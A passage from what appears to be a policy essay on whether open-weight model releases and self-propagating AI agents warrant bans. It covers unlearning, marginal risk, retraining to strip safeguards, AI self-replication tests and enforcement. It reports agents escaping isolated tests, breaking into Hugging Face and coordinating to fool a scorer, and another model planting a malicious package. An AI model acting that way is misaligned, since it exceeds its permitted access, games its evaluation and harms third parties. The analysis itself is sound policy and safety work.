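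One method adds a small module to each layer of the model for every sensitive subject. When the model reads a text on virology, training mostly changes the virology module and often leaves the rest of the model frozen. Deleting the module afterwards removes most of what the model learned from those texts. The main experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised computer code. Each subject made up about 0.25% of the training data. With its modules deleted, the model performed almost as if it had never seen the sensitive texts, and it resisted malicious retraining about as well as a model trained on filtered data. The method needed one training run, while filtering would have needed five.

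In a test where half of the training data had no labels, deleting the modules removed more of the sensitive knowledge than filtering did, because unlabelled virology texts still mostly changed the virology module. This is useful because nobody can label the whole internet correctly.

A developer could therefore publish the model without the modules and offer the complete version to vetted laboratories on its own servers. It would have to delete the modules from the published file, because anyone could switch a disabled module back on. Amodei has mentioned this research as a promising way to make open models safer. But the largest model tested had 5 billion parameters, about a two-hundredth the size of the biggest open models. The gap between complete and stripped models on the removed subjects widened with size, but larger stripped models still did better on those subjects than smaller stripped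 ones. Roland and colleagues have not yet worked out how to turn such a model into an assistant that follows instructions, and Anthropic is not sure it will ever use the method in its products.

None of this makes a release reversible. If a filtered model turned out to be dangerous anyway, its developer would be no better able to recall it. These methods can reduce how much dangerous knowledge is permanently released, but only in future models whose developers choose to use them.

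### How much danger a release adds

The marginal risk of releasing a model's weights is the danger that the release adds to what existing tools and models already make possible. If a model explains how a virus infects cells, for example, the comparison is with a textbook and a search engine. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and co-authors, turns this idea into a method. An analyst names a specific threat, then establishes how serious it is without open models and what defences already exist. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse, asks how hard it would be to defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions behind the answer. Kapoor and co-authors reviewed earlier studies of misuse and found that most had skipped some of these steps and so could not show how much risk open models added.

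The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, reached a similar conclusion in a July 2024 report. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently. It advised the government to collect and evaluate evidence of the risks and to be ready to act if they grew. The case for a ban in 2024 was therefore weak under the *Pfizer* judgment, which requires more than conjecture.

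Marginal risk is a flawed test for permanent acts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in risk can add up to a substantial one. Suppose a regulator allows any release that adds less than 5% to the existing danger. Because nobody can withdraw a published model, each release becomes part of the baseline for judging the next, so twelve releases that each add 4% would all pass and together raise the danger by 60%. A regulator therefore needs to limit the total danger as well as each addition.

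OpenAI tried to measure both before it published gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues simulated a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, whereas most developers had tested only the model they were about to release, with its safeguards intact. Wallace's team retrained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests, then trained one version on biology with access to a web browser and another on hacking exercises. They compared the results with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" danger level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives beginners meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

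The retrained biology model scored one point higher than o3 on one of the company's four tests and lower on the other three. On outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1, a leading open model, with web access. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The hacking version scored below o3 on every test, and without hints, no model completed any of the simulated network attacks. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release would add little danger.

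OpenAI was judging its own product, but its researchers did not retrain the rival open models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. However, they used fairly simple tools and limited training data, so a real attacker might have got more out of the model. Their conclusion is reasonable for a model published in August 2025.

It does not carry over to the models of late 2026. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its closed system ChatGPT Agent as High in biology as a precaution. Two months earlier, Anthropic had said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or make such weapons. The *International AI Safety Report* update put open models less than a year behind the best closed ones. If that gap held, an open model would have reached a similar level by about the middle of 2026, and Kimi K3 came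 close to the best American systems that July. Both companies protected their closed models with filters and monitoring, which a developer cannot keep in place after releasing a model's weights.

In April 2026 Anthropic said its Claude Mythos model had found weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. Open models have historically narrowed the gap within six to twelve months, so by the same calculation an open model with comparable cybersecurity ability would appear between October 2026 and April 2027.

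Attackers already use open models. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had observed a sharp increase in AI-driven attacks since September. The attackers combine widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to closed models. This makes attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Attackers can now find a forgotten password in minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years.

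The NCSC's account supports both sides. The increase is real, and an attacker who can easily try a great many targets is more dangerous than one who tries a few. But the NCSC also said that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. It did not separate the attacks that used open models from those that used resold access. Without open models, some of the attackers would have bought more resold access, so only part of the increase counts as marginal risk from open weights.

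The clearest documented harm comes from open image generators. According to Casper and colleagues, altered versions of these models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic images of child sexual abuse. This harm is grave and already occurring, which is a good reason to forbid making such images and to require developers of image models to keep abusive material out of their training data. But it is not evidence that publishing a language model would cause mass casualties, the harm that most proposed bans are meant to prevent.

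A court that followed *Pfizer* would probably find the biological danger more than hypothetical, since it rests on test results. The court might still ask whether those results were enough, because a company that says it cannot rule out a danger is saying that nobody has proved safety, which is not quite the same as evidence of harm.

### What open models are good for

Researchers can study a model far more thoroughly if they have its weights. Some work on alignment and on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is impossible through a service that only returns answers. Casper and colleagues note that after DeepSeek published R1, independent researchers could do safety research on a model close to the best available. Outsiders can also check a company's claims about its product. The Financial Times could show how weak Llama's safeguards were because it had the model.

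The permanence of a release is useful to researchers, who can repeat an experiment on the same model for as long as somebody keeps a copy. A company may change or retire a hosted model at any time, and then nobody can repeat experiments done on the old version.

Security teams also benefit from open models, which Tse and colleagues note they can adapt and run on their own equipment, both to search for weaknesses and to respond to attacks. A hospital may be unwilling, or legally unable, to send its internal records to an outside company during a break-in. The hacking software in the NCSC's account was originally designed for testing one's own defences. But David Chismon, an NCSC official, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. His forecast concerns AI in general, and withholding open models would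 take tools away from defenders as well as attackers.

Open models also benefit people whom large companies may neglect. Developers can adapt them to languages with few speakers, and clinics can use them where internet access is unreliable or patient data must stay on site. Poorer countries can study and modify advanced AI without negotiating with a foreign supplier.

Few people have measured these benefits or the catastrophic risks. *Beyond the Binary* notes that studies of the economic effect of open models are scarce. It cites an estimate that open-source software will eventually add about 2.2% to national incomes worldwide, but such software is only loosely comparable to model weights, because anyone can read and modify its code line by line, while weights are a file of numbers. It also counts nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects on GitHub in 2024, about twice as many as a year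 earlier, but that count measures activity rather than value. Tse and colleagues have a stake in the answer, since three of the eight contributors work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. Their list of benefits is still plausible, and they are equally direct about the risks.

Much of this value can be had without publishing the most dangerous model. A clinic that wants to summarise notes offline can probably use a model from last year. Safety researchers are a harder case because they need access to the newest systems to find out how those systems fail.

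### Measures short of a ban

Hosted access keeps the model under the developer's control. Customers can use the model and, if the company allows it, retrain a version that stays on the company's servers. Researchers have weakened safeguards through such retraining services too, but the company can watch for this and stop it. Hosted access poorly serves people who need privacy, work offline, or do research that requires looking inside the model. Access for vetted laboratories would help the researchers. Roland and colleagues point out that such arrangements are usually crude, because they give a user either all of the model's abilities or a model that is weaker in every respect. Removable modules would allow finer distinctions, if they work at full scale.

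Licence terms are the weakest measure. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open models, and *Beyond the Binary* mentions allegations that Chinese military users ignored it.

Staged access gives a developer time to notice unexpected uses and change its plans before publishing the weights. Delaying release also gives defenders time to prepare, though how much this helps depends on how fast they work. Suppose defenders with early access to a model fix 10% of the remaining vulnerable computer systems each month. After six months, 53% of the systems would still be exposed, and after a year, 28%. A year's delay would remove most of the added danger in this example. The same delay would help far less against a new biological threat if the defence took several years to build.

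If a regulator treats hosted access as an alternative to a ban, then banning the model itself would go too far. But a rule that allows hosting and forbids publishing the weights is still a ban on publication, and hosting makes that ban less burdensome. The London Protocol's rules on dumping waste at sea are similar, because the waste can usually go somewhere else.

The measures short of a ban on publication are filtering, testing, staged access and delay. For most models, at least one of these is enough. They might all fail for a model that remained dangerous after filtering, in a field where defenders need years to prepare, but it is not known whether such a model exists.

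### The criteria applied

| Criterion | Open-weight release | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Persists | Partly met | Copies last indefinitely, but they do nothing without a user, and better defences can make an old model harmless |
| Spreads beyond control | Plainly met | Anyone can copy, alter and pass on the file |
| Cannot be recalled | Plainly met | Hosting sites can make a model harder to find but cannot delete private copies |
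| Credible evidence of grave harm | Disputed | Tests give reason for concern about the newest models, but documented attacks mostly exploit familiar weaknesses |
| No lesser measure would do | Disputed | Lesser measures are enough for most models, but perhaps not for one that greatly helps with biological weapons |

The dispute over grave harm is partly empirical, and one experiment could settle much of it. Two questions in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) are a good starting point: whether an attacker could retrain the model to reach the High level, and whether publishing it would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. The first answer would put an upper limit on the total danger, and the second would show how much publication adds. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also calls for tests of worst-case misuse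 that include deliberate retraining.

OpenAI used written tests, which only indirectly measure what a person could do in a laboratory. A more convincing experiment would give beginners harmless tasks that resemble the difficult steps in making a biological weapon. All of them would have the internet and the best existing open models, and a randomly chosen half would also have the new model. Specialists would first remove the safeguards from all the models and retrain them with equal effort, which would avoid the flaw in OpenAI's comparison. If 5% of people succeeded without the new model and 15% with it, an experiment with about 140 people in each group would detect the difference four times out of five.

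If the second group did clearly better, by enough to reach the High level, the model would meet the fourth criterion. If there were no difference, the case for banning its release would be weak but not refuted, because a real attacker might find a better way to use the model. Such tests show only the least that a determined opponent could achieve, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge about their own attacks. Evaluators would therefore have to repeat the experiment as tools improved.

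## Whether deploying self-propagating AI agents meets them

A self-propagating agent would run itself and start further copies, whereas a published model does nothing until a person runs it. This makes the agent the closest digital parallel to a gene drive. There is no public evidence so far that an AI agent has sustained itself this way outside a test, but computer worms have done so since the 1980s, and by 2026 AI agents could carry out most of the steps in laboratory tests.

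### What self-propagation requires

To spread, an agent needs a model to run on, either its own copy of the weights or access to a model that a company hosts. It also needs computing power, which it could rent or steal, and it has to get the new copy running on that hardware. The copies must then survive attempts to remove them, or at least multiply faster than people remove them. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a similar list that also includes obtaining money.

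Each requirement gives someone a chance to stop the agent. If it relies on a hosted model, the company hosting the model can close the account, which stops every copy using it. An agent built on open weights carries its model with it, so no company can shut it down this way. Computing power limits AI agents more than it limits ordinary malicious software. A worm can be small enough to run on almost any computer, while one of the open models in the experiments below fills 119 gigabytes and needs two data-centre chips.

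### The Morris worm and Conficker

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another over a network. On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released one to demonstrate weaknesses in computer security. He meant it to spread unnoticed, but he misjudged how often it would copy itself onto machines that already had it. Computers across the United States slowed down or crashed. The usual estimate is that the worm infected 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet at the time, though this was little better than a guess. Morris and a friend sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late to help. Administrators still got rid of the worm within days by disconnecting machines and sharing fixes.

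The Conficker worm lasted far longer. It appeared in November 2008, about a month after Microsoft issued an update fixing the weakness it used, and infected millions of computers within months. A coalition of companies and researchers took control of the internet addresses where it was due to fetch instructions, so its creators could no longer direct it. Six years later, researchers at Delft University of Technology found nearly a million machines still infected.

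Neither worm was irreversible in the strict sense, since any owner could remove it from their machine. Conficker survived because many owners never noticed it or didn't bother to remove it, and nobody could afford to visit them all. That fits the second sense of irreversibility, in which reversal is possible but prohibitively expensive. But the leftover copies did fairly little harm, because without instructions they only searched for more machines to infect. An AI agent might not need instructions, so it could keep doing harm after being cut off from its authors.

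Prosecutors charged Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which made it a crime to intentionally access certain computers without authorisation if this destroyed information or kept legitimate users out, and caused losses of at least $1,000. Morris argued that he had not intended any damage. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that prosecutors had to prove only that he intended the unauthorised access, and upheld his conviction. His sentence was three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

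The law punished the break-in and the damage. It would have applied equally to a program that broke into one computer and never copied itself, and it would not have applied if every owner had agreed to take the worm. This leaves two gaps for AI agents. An agent that copied itself onto servers it had paid for would not enter any computer without authorisation. Morris intended his worm to enter other people's machines, but a company whose agents break in against its wishes may lack the intent that the offence requires.

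### Agents that copy themselves in tests

The first widely reported result came from Fudan University in Shanghai. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues gave two open models, from Meta and Alibaba, the tools to operate a computer and told them to copy themselves. One succeeded in half of the trials and the other in 90%. In a follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), the group found that 11 of 32 systems could copy themselves. Pan and colleagues warned that such systems could eventually form "an AI species". Their experiment shows only that models could copy themselves when they already had access to the machines they needed and nobody tried to stop them.

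RepliBench, a broader test that AISI published in 2025, divided replication into 20 families of tasks. In 15 of them, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts. Models could rent servers, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last.

An agent that can succeed at each separate task may still fail to complete the whole sequence. Suppose an agent must complete four steps and has a 50% chance of completing each one within ten attempts, or about 7% per attempt. If it gets only one attempt at each step, it completes all four about once in 50,000 runs. If it gets ten attempts at each, it succeeds in about 6% of runs. Defenders therefore gain a lot if they can make it harder for an agent to try again after a failure.

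In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research tested the whole sequence in May by telling an agent to break into a computer, install a working copy of a model there and start it. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests. The researchers excluded runs in which a model refused the task, which makes some success rates look much higher.

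| Model doing the work | Success, leaving out refusals | Success, counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open) | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open) | 33% | 27% |

The improvement within a year is striking, but only the open models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of the larger Qwen model instead. The 81% figure therefore measures how well Claude can plant a weaker model on an easy target.

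Some of those copies made further copies. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a server in Canada and spread to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction. The researchers then ended the experiment. They had made every target easy, with a single simple weakness, no defences and enough hardware to run the model. They had also told the agent where to find each target. Air and colleagues expect that finding such machines on the real internet would be the main obstacle.

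Another experiment, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), released a worm directed by a language model on an isolated network of 33 machines. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that over 15 seven-day runs, the worm copied itself onto an average of 20.4 machines and reached up to seven generations. Individual attacks often failed, but other copies continued attacking. The worm also exploited three weaknesses that became public only after the model's training had ended, so an update against one known weakness, which would have stopped Conficker, might not be enough here. This network was also deliberately vulnerable, and ordinary measures such as isolating infected machines would still block the worm's spread.

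### Surviving the people who try to remove them

Like a gene drive, a self-copying agent spreads only if each copy leaves more than one successor on average. If a copy makes n attempts before somebody removes it, and each attempt succeeds with probability p, the average number of successors is

R = n × p

and the population of copies grows if R is greater than 1.

In the Palisade experiment, each replication took between 30 and 60 minutes, and 6% of attempts succeeded at the third machine in a chain. At one attempt an hour, a copy would have to survive for about 17 hours to replace itself. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder, which would allow 240 attempts and about 14 successors. This assumes that every machine the agent tries is as easy to compromise as those in the experiment. If only one machine in fifty were that easy, ten days would yield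 0.3 successors and the agent would die out, so the scarcity of suitable targets matters more here than the model's skill in a test.

The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, assessed how well the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally might withstand defenders. It considered "rogue deployments", groups of agents that run without human knowledge. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. But METR did not think they could have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company using them, as Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* reports.

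*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that the evidence is thin. It grades 19 studies on how well their tests represent the real world, and rates autonomous replication as "speculative" because the two studies it found on the subject point in opposite directions. Three of the six researchers work at or are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, so they had no obvious interest in rating the evidence as weak. However, the paper covers only systems available up to mid-2025, before the improvement that Air and colleagues measured.

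Uuk and colleagues add that researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities realistically without acting irresponsibly. Gene drives raise the same difficulty, since a sufficiently realistic trial would be a release. Researchers could run better experiments on closed networks, with skilled defenders trying to remove the agent. These could show whether copies survive the defenders' efforts, but not how many suitable machines exist outside the test network.

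### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 AI agents attacked real companies' systems on their own initiative. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on computers that it had meant to isolate from the internet and from each other. The agents got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim was to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

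This incident does not show an agent sustaining itself independently. The agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, but they depended on test runs that OpenAI had started, and the attack wound down after many of those runs ended on 12 July. OpenAI later quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible, which it could do because it still controlled them.

The message board was more persistent than any single agent. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that staff unknowingly wiped an earlier board when they rebuilt the software hosting it, and that agents had created a new one by 8 July. OpenAI believes the habit came from training in which agents worked together. A behaviour can therefore reappear in new agents without any program copying itself, and a law that defined propagation as the copying of weights would not cover this.

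In September Anthropic published an assessment of four break-ins by Claude models during similar tests. Each run involved one agent working alone for 10 to 34 hours. The company found no attempt to coordinate with other agents or conceal evidence, and no goal beyond the exercise. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it, but the model itself did not spread. These four incidents do not show an agent sustaining itself in the wild either.

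These incidents do weaken one objection to the laboratory results, that agents can break only into systems that researchers have made easy to break into. They also show that people may be slow to notice. Agents gained control of Hugging Face servers on 11 July, and OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July. Anthropic did not find the earliest of its four incidents, which happened in January, until August. A self-copying agent that went unnoticed for a week would have ample time to reproduce if it could find suitable machines.

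No one had decided to release these agents. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the word "rogue" fits if it means that the model acted far beyond what OpenAI intended, rather than that it had malicious goals of its own. A ban on deliberately deploying self-propagating agents would not have covered this accident. Preventing such accidents requires rules on containment and monitoring.

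### Proposed red lines

The best-known proposal for a ban came from an International Dialogues on AI Safety meeting of Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing in March 2024. Its signatories, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, wrote that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025 and supported by more than 200 prominent people, asked governments to agree on international prohibitions by the end of 2026. Its examples of possible red lines include AI systems that can replicate without human authorisation.

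Both proposals cover what a system can do, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Read literally, the Beijing wording would prohibit Qwen3.6-27B, which anyone can already download, because the model can copy itself if somebody tells it to and the target is easy enough. A ban on deployment would leave the model legal but forbid setting it to spread.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI in the United States. Their announcement cited the attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, says that a new federal agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities from AI systems, and gives two examples: subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorised cyberattacks. It does not list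 self-replication, though an agent that spread by breaking into computers would come under the second example. The ban itself covers systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity, so a simpler agent could copy itself without meeting either description.

Other American bills are milder. Rep. Sherman's office describes one that would fund research into monitoring AI systems for self-replication and preventing it. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced four days after OpenAI detected the July break-in, would require large developers to be able to throttle their systems. That would help while an agent runs on its developer's servers, but not against copies running elsewhere on open weights.

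Anthropic and OpenAI loosened their own rules on autonomous replication as measured capability rose. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic once listed replication among the capabilities that would trigger stronger safeguards, but had dropped it by 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer holds up a release.

### Useful software also copies itself

One objection to banning self-copying is that ordinary software does it routinely. A shopping site may start extra copies of its program when customers arrive and shut them down at night. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. In one of its tests, an agent must keep a service running as demand changes, just as the shopping site does. An agent that copied itself for this purpose would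 meet the definition while doing its assigned task.

Good intentions do not distinguish the two cases either. In 2003 a worm called Welchia entered computers without permission, removed another worm and installed Microsoft's security update. Its traffic overloaded networks, including the US Navy's.

A better definition would forbid deploying an AI system that launches working copies of itself on computers or in numbers that no responsible person has approved, if its operator cannot reliably stop all the copies. The table applies both conditions to familiar cases, treating the older programs as if they were AI systems.

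| System | Starts unapproved copies | Operator cannot stop them all | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping site that expands within a set limit | No | No | No |
| File-sharing program that people install themselves | No | Yes | No |
| Morris worm or Welchia | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent that keeps renting servers for new copies and ignores orders to stop | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Criminal's worm with a working off switch | Yes | No | No, but existing law punishes the break-ins |

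The definition separates these cases fairly well, and it covers the agent on rented servers, which the law applied to Morris would not. It also leaves open-weight release to separate rules, because people make those copies themselves. The second condition is its weakness, since Morris presumably did not expect to lose control, and an operator may honestly believe that an off switch will work when it won't. A regulator could first require a demonstration on a closed network, as it might before a field trial of a modified insect. An automatic expiry date, similar to a gene drive that fades, would add another safeguard unless the agent could rewrite its own code to remove the date.

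### The criteria for agents and for weights

| Criterion | Self-propagating agent | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|
| Persists | Not yet shown | Partly met |
| Spreads beyond control | Met by an agent that fits the definition | Plainly met |
| Cannot be recalled | Partly met | Plainly met |
| Credible evidence of grave harm | Disputed | Disputed |
| No lesser measure would do | Mostly met | Disputed |

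Model weights and self-propagating agents differ most on the criterion of persistence. A weights file can sit on a disk indefinitely at no cost, but a running agent needs electricity, expensive chips and a machine whose owner hasn't noticed it. An agent that did survive would meet the criterion better than weights do, because it would keep acting without a user. Simple software such as the Conficker worm has survived this way, but no experiment has yet shown that an AI agent can do so against defenders.

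Self-propagating agents are also easier in principle to recall than published model weights, because the owners of infected computers want them removed, while people who download a model usually want to keep it. Defenders removed the Morris worm in days but never fully eradicated Conficker. An AI agent that varied its methods would probably be harder to remove than either worm, although its size would make it easier to detect. But if it ran on open weights, someone could restart it from the published file after defenders had removed every running copy.

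There is good evidence that self-spreading software can do grave harm. In 2017 the WannaCry worm locked files on more than 200,000 computers and forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. WannaCry did this without AI, so a court would need to know how much worse an AI agent would be. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals using agents to automate known attacks than about AI spreading by itself. A cybersecurity expert in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* pointed out that malware has copied itself for decades, and said in May that he knew of no self-copying malware in the wild that used a local language model. A court that followed *Pfizer* could accept that the spread is more than hypothetical and still ask what harm it would cause.

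The fifth criterion favours a ban on these agents more than a ban on open weights. Withholding weights deprives researchers and clinics of something they cannot fully get another way, and forbidding a malaria gene drive may mean more people die of malaria. It is hard to name a comparable benefit from an agent that its operator cannot stop, since a company that wants a thousand copies can approve them itself. Milder rules, such as requiring a tested off switch and limiting the number of copies, are enough for agents that stay under control, and they amount to a ban on agents designed to escape control, which could not comply with them.

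## Whether a ban on publishing or deploying can be enforced

Even a partly enforceable ban on publishing model weights can be worth having if it prevents enough harm. Critics often call such a ban unenforceable and therefore worthless because nobody can recall published weights, but most laws are only partly enforceable. Police have never stopped all sales of counterfeit medicines, and hardly anyone concludes that governments should legalise them. How much harm a ban prevents depends on where officials can intervene. They can act before a developer releases a model, at release, while copies circulate, or after somebody misuses one. Their powers differ greatly between these points, even within a single country and even if no foreign company publishes anything comparable.

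### Before release

Training a leading model is hard to hide. It takes thousands of specialised chips, a lot of electricity and staff with rare skills, so officials already know most of the companies that can do it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations poses a "systemic risk", and its developer must test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

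Efficient models can fall below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 training operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text, and many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. A model that uses 30 billion parameters per token and trains on 15 trillion tokens needs 6 × 30 billion × 15 trillion = 2.7 × 10^24 operations. That is about a quarter of the threshold, even if the model has a trillion parameters in total. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, but only if it knows about the model.

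Alterations to a finished model are very hard to detect at this point. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20, through OpenAI's retraining service. No threshold for computing power could detect retraining on that scale. Testing before release can partly make up for this gap if evaluators assume that someone will remove the safeguards, as OpenAI's evaluators did with gpt-oss.

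Chips and weights can also go missing. In December 2025, American prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about eight months. At roughly $30,000 each, that is more than 5,000 chips. Running at 40% of their top speed, 5,000 chips would perform 10^25 operations in about two months, so smuggling on this scale could matter if one buyer got all the chips. But prosecutors did find this network, and chips are far easier to count than copies of a file.

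### A licence to publish

Publication is the last point at which one decision can prevent all copies of a model's weights. It is also easy to detect, because a developer who wants people to use a model has to tell them about it. Regulators could enforce a licensing law against any company with offices, staff and bank accounts in the country. The law would be harder to enforce against a thief or an employee who leaked the weights anonymously. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan.

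The United States has no such licence. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs agencies to protect government systems against AI-enabled attacks and to work with companies on AI security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Developers may give the government early access to models with advanced hacking abilities. The signed text rules out treating this early access as a licensing or clearance requirement, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

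In August the White House showed the main AI companies its framework for these voluntary reviews. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) cited people familiar with the framework, who said it covered only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities. American open-weight models were exempt, though they might face review later if their capabilities jumped. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not check these details.

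The exemption is backwards if the concern is irreversibility, because an open model gets only one chance at review. One proposal, from an essay in Tech Policy Press, is to require developers to reduce foreseeable risks whether or not they publish the weights. The one reasonable defence of the exemption is that open models usually trail closed ones, so reviewing the best closed model gives early warning of what open models will soon be able to do. That warning is useful only if somebody can act on it when the open model arrives.

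Congress is considering stronger powers. On 2 December 2026 Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare it with two rivals:

| Bill | Who tests | Power over release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block a release |
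| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | A licence is required before any release of an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal standards, but the government can block dangerous models |

Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, which suggests that its practice has become stricter than the executive order's wording.

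Under the SAFE draft, evaluators would test a model before its developer used it internally and again before release. The first test is important for self-propagating agents because the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped from a company's own tests. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

The bills differ in how much proof they require. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". That standard resembles the grave and imminent peril that Hungary failed to prove in the Danube dams case, and it requires more proof than precaution does. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, evaluators would ask whether a model's expected benefits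 outweighed its catastrophic risk, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). That test is close to Sunstein's approach of weighing losses on both sides.

The SAFE draft's main weakness is timing. The Commerce Secretary would get the emergency powers almost at once, but most other provisions would start 18 months later. Even if Congress had passed the bill in the week of its release, those provisions would not have applied until June 2028. Casper and colleagues estimate that open models are 6 to 12 months behind the leading systems. If that gap holds, open models as capable as the leading systems of December 2026 would be available by the end of 2027, before those provisions applied.

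### Why export rules exempt published files

Export law already requires licences for sending some software and technical information to foreigners. But it generally exempts unclassified material that anyone may obtain and pass on, which limits its use as a faster route. This is partly because a licence cannot keep foreigners from reading what is already in a public library. The exemption also has a constitutional reason, since Justice Department lawyers advised in 1978 that the government could not make private scientists seek permission before publishing their ideas about cryptography.

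Under a US rule of January 2025, a company would have needed a licence to send the weights of its most powerful closed AI models to many foreign customers, but the exemption for publishing would have let it release the same weights to the whole world without one. The Commerce Department abandoned the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply.

On 12 June 2026 the department applied export controls to an AI model for the first time. It told Anthropic to get a licence before providing Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, including one living in the United States. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that the stated reason was a possible way around the models' safeguards against hacking. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. By 1 July the department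 had reversed its decision on Fable 5.

The order took effect quickly because Anthropic ran the models on servers it controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights, it could not have cut off access to them, and the exemption would probably have protected anyone passing them on. Whether using a model on a company's own servers counts as exporting it is also doubtful, since the user never receives the weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help, but only "at the right chokepoints". The obvious chokepoints are chips and unpublished weights.

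### The case of the printable gun

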